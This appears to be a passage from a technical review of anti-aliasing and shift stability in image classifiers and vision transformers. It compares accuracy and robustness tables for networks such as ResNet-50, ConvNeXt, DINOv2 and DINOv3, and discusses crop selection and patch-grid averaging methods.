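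Piper and colleagues also attached their full front end to EfficientNet-B0 and to CORnet-Z, a compact network loosely modelled on the visual cortex. They trained each version twice without PRIME:

| Backbone | Clean, ordinary | Clean, EVNet | Corrupted, ordinary | Corrupted, EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORnet-Z | 53.2% | 44.7% | 18.0% | 21.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.1% | 61.4% | 30.3% | 34.1% |
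| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 70.4% | 38.8% | 41.9% |

All three networks gained a similar amount on corrupted images, 3.1 to 3.8 points, and most of each gain came from noise. On noisy images, accuracy rose from 6.4% to 20.0% for CORnet-Z and from 18.7% to 30.7% for EfficientNet-B0. All three got worse on images with weather corruptions.

The loss of clean accuracy is smallest for the most accurate backbone. Stronger networks might adapt better to a fixed front end, but three different designs are too few to establish a trend. Piper and colleagues suggest that EfficientNet loses accuracy because an automated search tuned its architecture to ordinary ImageNet images, and CORnet-Z because it has few spare features. Training may matter too, since their ordinary EfficientNet-B0 reached only 68.1%, while the one in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiments reached 76.4%. The front end has therefore not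 yet been tested on a well-trained version of this backbone.

Filters do little for EfficientNet-B0 even with augmentation. With RandAugment, they raised its clean accuracy from 76.98% to 77.17%, a difference about as large as the spread between runs.

All these backbones are small. ResNet-50 is the largest that Piper and colleagues tried, with about 26 million parameters, and they tested no transformer.

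### What newer designs change

Some newer convolutional networks already filter at the point where ResNet-50 aliases most, so they are partly anti-aliased before an engineer adds any further filtering. In the "D" variant of ResNet, the strided skip connection averages each 2 by 2 block before its 1 by 1 convolution. This average is the [1,1] blur, applied where Vasconcelos and colleagues found filtering most useful.

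The networks in timm, a large open library of image models, give some idea of what is left to gain. Hugging Face's *Model card for seresnextaa101d_32x8d.sw_in12k_ft_in1k_288* lists the ImageNet accuracy of many of them, including three pairs that share a training recipe and differ in anti-aliasing. These are the results on 224-pixel images:

| Network | Recipe label | Ordinary | Anti-aliased | Images per second, ordinary | Images per second, anti-aliased |
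|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | bt | 78.46% | 79.31% | 3,454 | 2,524 |
| ResNet-50 | a1h | 80.67% | 80.63% | 3,452 | 3,034 |
| SE-ResNeXt-101-D | ah | 83.68% | 83.86% | 986 | 923 |

The gain is 0.85 points for the weakest baseline, about the same as Zhang's, and close to zero for the other two. A better training recipe may already provide the regularisation that the blur supplied. But the type of filter also varies, and each figure appears to come from one set of trained weights. The card includes no consistency or corruption scores, so the filters may still improve stability even where they no longer raise accuracy.

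Patch embeddings are a different case. Because neighbouring patches never overlap, the strongest simple blur that the embedding can learn is the average over a patch. At a width and stride of 16, the gain of that average at the token grid's limit, $1/32$ cycles per pixel, is

$$\frac{\sin(16\pi/32)}{16\,\sin(\pi/32)} \approx 0.64.$$

A wave that the grid can only just represent therefore keeps 64% of its amplitude, and so do slightly faster waves that alias.

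Training puts little pressure on a transformer to learn such a blur anyway. A 16 by 16 colour patch contains 768 numbers, and a token in a standard mid-sized vision transformer has 768 channels, so the embedding can keep everything in the patch. Ribeiro and Schön's networks similarly used many channels to tell aliased waves apart. Each transformer token still changes in a complicated way when the picture moves by one pixel, and later layers have to learn that the different versions mean the same thing. A filter in front of the embedding would reduce this change only by discarding detail, which is why the Alias-Free ViT embeds the image in several smaller steps.

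Size alone doesn't seem to make a model robust to shifts. Michaeli and Soudry compared a standard ViT-Base, which has 86 million parameters, with three hybrids that include convolutions or local windows and have about 20 to 28 million parameters. Under crop shifts of up to six pixels, the ViT-Base had the largest worst-case drop in accuracy. To their surprise, it was more robust than the ordinary versions of all three hybrids under sub-pixel shifts with bilinear interpolation.

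### The case for scale

A network trained on enough varied images may learn to ignore shifts without any special architecture. In *Generalization to translation shifts*, Gunasekar (2022) trained networks on CIFAR images at the centre of a 48 by 48 frame, then measured how accuracy changed as the test images moved away from the centre. Augmentation made the networks more robust to these shifts. Gunasekar also suggested that with extremely large datasets, robustness might come from the amount of data instead of from assumptions built into the model. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so these experiments cannot test that suggestion.

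Shifman and Weiss tested models that other groups had already trained, including OpenCLIP, which learned to match images with captions from two billion pairs, and DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images. They also tested ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt, all trained only on ImageNet, and the alias-free convnet. The test images were 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays inside every possible crop, so no shift could push it out of view.

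Shifman and Weiss counted changes in the predicted label (the first two columns of results below) and in the network's internal representation, a list of 512 to 2,048 numbers (the last two columns). They used the representation to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shifted picture retrieved the same neighbour. All figures are for crop shifts of one pixel. "Worst" means that no allowed shift changed the result.

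| Network | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst | Same neighbour, random shift | Same neighbour, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 94.5% | 86.5% | 76.0% | 46.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 96.1% | 89.8% | 83.1% | 59.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 97.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% | 65.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 94.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 97.6% | 93.5% | 84.8% | 62.4% |
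| Alias-free convnet | 74.9% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |

The large-scale models are not invariant to shifts. A one-pixel shift can change DINOv2's label for 6.5% of the photographs and its nearest neighbour for 38%. The large-scale models are no more stable than ConvNeXt-L, which was trained only on ImageNet and scores slightly higher than DINOv2 in all four tests. With 1,000 images, differences of about a point could be chance, but the table gives no evidence that more data made DINOv2 more stable than an accurate network trained on less. OpenCLIP's labels are harder to compare, because Shifman and Weiss classified its images by their nearest neighbours instead of training a linear classifier.

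Larger networks seem to be more stable under shifts. A one-pixel shift can change the predicted label of 10.2% of photographs with ConvNeXt-T, but only 5.7% with ConvNeXt-L. The alias-free convnet, which is based on ConvNeXt-T, lowers this to 2.7%, so in this test changing the architecture reduced instability more than enlarging the network did.

All the models look worse on the neighbour test, but its results need careful interpretation. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the test picture, so a negligible change in the representation can alter which one ranks first. A changed neighbour therefore doesn't imply that a useful prediction would change. The widely quoted 11% failure rate for the alias-free convnet under one-pixel shifts comes from this test, whereas the convnet's predicted label changed for fewer than 3% of photographs.

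Stability also has to be weighed against accuracy. DINOv2 classifies 84.1% of photographs correctly, and one-pixel shifts can change its label on at most 6.5%. If both figures describe the same images, at least 77.6% must be correct at every allowed shift. The alias-free convnet cannot exceed its unshifted accuracy of 74.9%, so DINOv2 is the better choice for a user who wants correct answers under one-pixel shifts, even though its predictions are less stable. At nine pixels, DINOv2's guaranteed minimum drops to 68.3%, so the same reasoning doesn't show which is better.

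### Choosing the crop instead of changing the network

Shifman and Weiss propose a method that leaves the network untouched, Robust Inference by Crop Selection:

1. Score every possible crop of a fixed size within the image, using a fixed function of the crop's pixels.
2. Choose the crop with the highest score, provided that it also beats its eight immediate neighbours and doesn't lie at the edge of the range.
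3. Give only this crop to the network.

When the camera moves slightly, nearly all the same crops remain available, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives identical pixels. Polyphase sampling applies the same principle to feature maps instead of the image. The highest-scoring crop doesn't need to be centred on the object. One of the two scoring functions multiplies the pixels by a random pattern, and the other detects large blobs that differ from their surroundings.

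A counting argument gives the guarantee. Let the image be $n$ pixels wide and the crop $k$, so that there are $m = n-k+1$ possible positions in each direction. If the image can shift by up to $\Delta$ pixels either way, the shifted versions contain $(m+2\Delta)^2$ different crops between them, and $(m-2\Delta)^2$ of these appear in every version. Provided that the highest score is equally likely to fall on any crop, the same crop wins in every version with a probability of at least

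$$\left(\frac{m-2\Delta}{m+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

For a 140-pixel crop of a 224-pixel image, $m = 85$. The probability is $(83/87)^2$, or 91%, for one-pixel shifts, and 42% for nine-pixel shifts. Actual stability is higher, because a network often gives the same label to two different crops.

The crop contains only 39% of the image's area, and the cost in accuracy depends on the network. These are the results with the blob detector:

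| Network | Accuracy, whole image | Accuracy, selected crop | Same label in the worst case, whole image | Same label in the worst case, selected crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 72.9% | 89.8% | 97.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 78.9% | 94.4% | 98.5% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 65.8% | 85.4% | 97.8% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 82.4% | 93.5% | 98.8% |

Shifman and Weiss describe the loss as about 1%. That is roughly right for DINOv2, but the ConvNeXts lose about five points. The trade-off looks worthwhile for DINOv2, whose guaranteed minimum accuracy under one-pixel shifts rises from 77.6% to 81.2%. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss if the method selects the usual 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, but $m$ is then only 33 and the guarantee falls to 78%.

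If the crops may wrap around the edges, every cyclic shift of an image contains the same set of crops, and the guarantee becomes 100% for whole-pixel shifts. DINOv2 then keeps 83.9% accuracy, higher than any network with built-in cyclic invariance in the comparison. The method requires no training, but it doesn't cover sub-pixel shifts.

### DINOv3 and the position of the patch grid

Researchers have tested newer encoders more on dense prediction, where a network gives an output for every pixel, than on classification. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) studied DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. The paper's method runs the same image through the model four times, with the patch grid in its usual position and then shifted by half a patch horizontally, vertically and in both directions. It then realigns and averages the outputs.

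| Task and score | DINOv2, one grid | DINOv2, four grids | DINOv3, one grid | DINOv3, four grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, ADE20K (overlap) | 43.8 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 49.6 |
| Segmentation, synthetic to real streets (overlap) | 32.9 | 33.8 | 36.0 | 36.9 |
| Matching points between photographs (accuracy) | 24.4% | 28.2% | 39.0% | 40.0% |

Averaging also lowered DINOv3's depth-estimation error by 3.5%. The gains were smaller for DINOv3 than for DINOv2 on two of the three tasks, which could mean the newer model depends less on where the grid starts.

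Some of the improvement comes from averaging several predictions, which usually helps, rather than from removing that dependence. Ercan therefore compared the method with other ways of using four passes. On real street scenes, one pass scored 52.90, four passes with ordinary whole-pixel shifts scored 53.22, and four evenly spaced grids scored 53.53, so generic averaging alone gives about half of the gain. The half-patch offsets also give outputs at positions between the original patches, which could sharpen the result even for a perfectly equivariant model. Sixteen grids reached only 53.58, and four already take more than four times as long as one.

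*What DINO saw* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. A simple segmentation classifier on DINOv2's features scored 0.762 on the original images and 0.760 after a cyclic shift. But an average score can stay the same while some pixels' labels become wrong and others become correct. Also, if the shift was a whole number of patches, it left the contents of every patch intact and tested only the positional encoding.

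Neither experiment measures how often DINOv3 changes an image's label after a one-pixel shift. The label tests on DINOv2 and Rosenfeld and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash show that large models from 2023 to 2025 still had the problem, but they do not show how stable the newest encoders are.

### Anti-aliased networks trained on more data

The models that Shifman and Weiss compared differ in architecture, training method and data at once. Testing whether filters still help at scale would require training the same large network with and without them on the same large dataset. No published experiment seems to do this for consistency or corruption error, with either filters or V1 front ends.

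The timm library contains several anti-aliased networks trained first on ImageNet-12k, a larger dataset with about 12,000 classes, and then on ImageNet. One of them, an SE-ResNeXt-101-D, reaches 86.5% accuracy on 288-pixel images, and Hugging Face's *Model card for seresnextaa201d_32x8d.sw_in12k_ft_in1k_384* describes a larger one. Hugging Face lists no network without anti-aliasing filters that had the same pretraining, so these results show only that the filters are compatible with high accuracy.

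When trained on ImageNet alone and tested on 288-pixel images, SE-ResNeXt-101-D scores 84.6% with anti-aliasing and 84.4% without it. The anti-aliased version with ImageNet-12k pretraining and a different recipe scores another 1.9 points higher, which in a rough comparison is about nine times the gain from the anti-aliasing filters.
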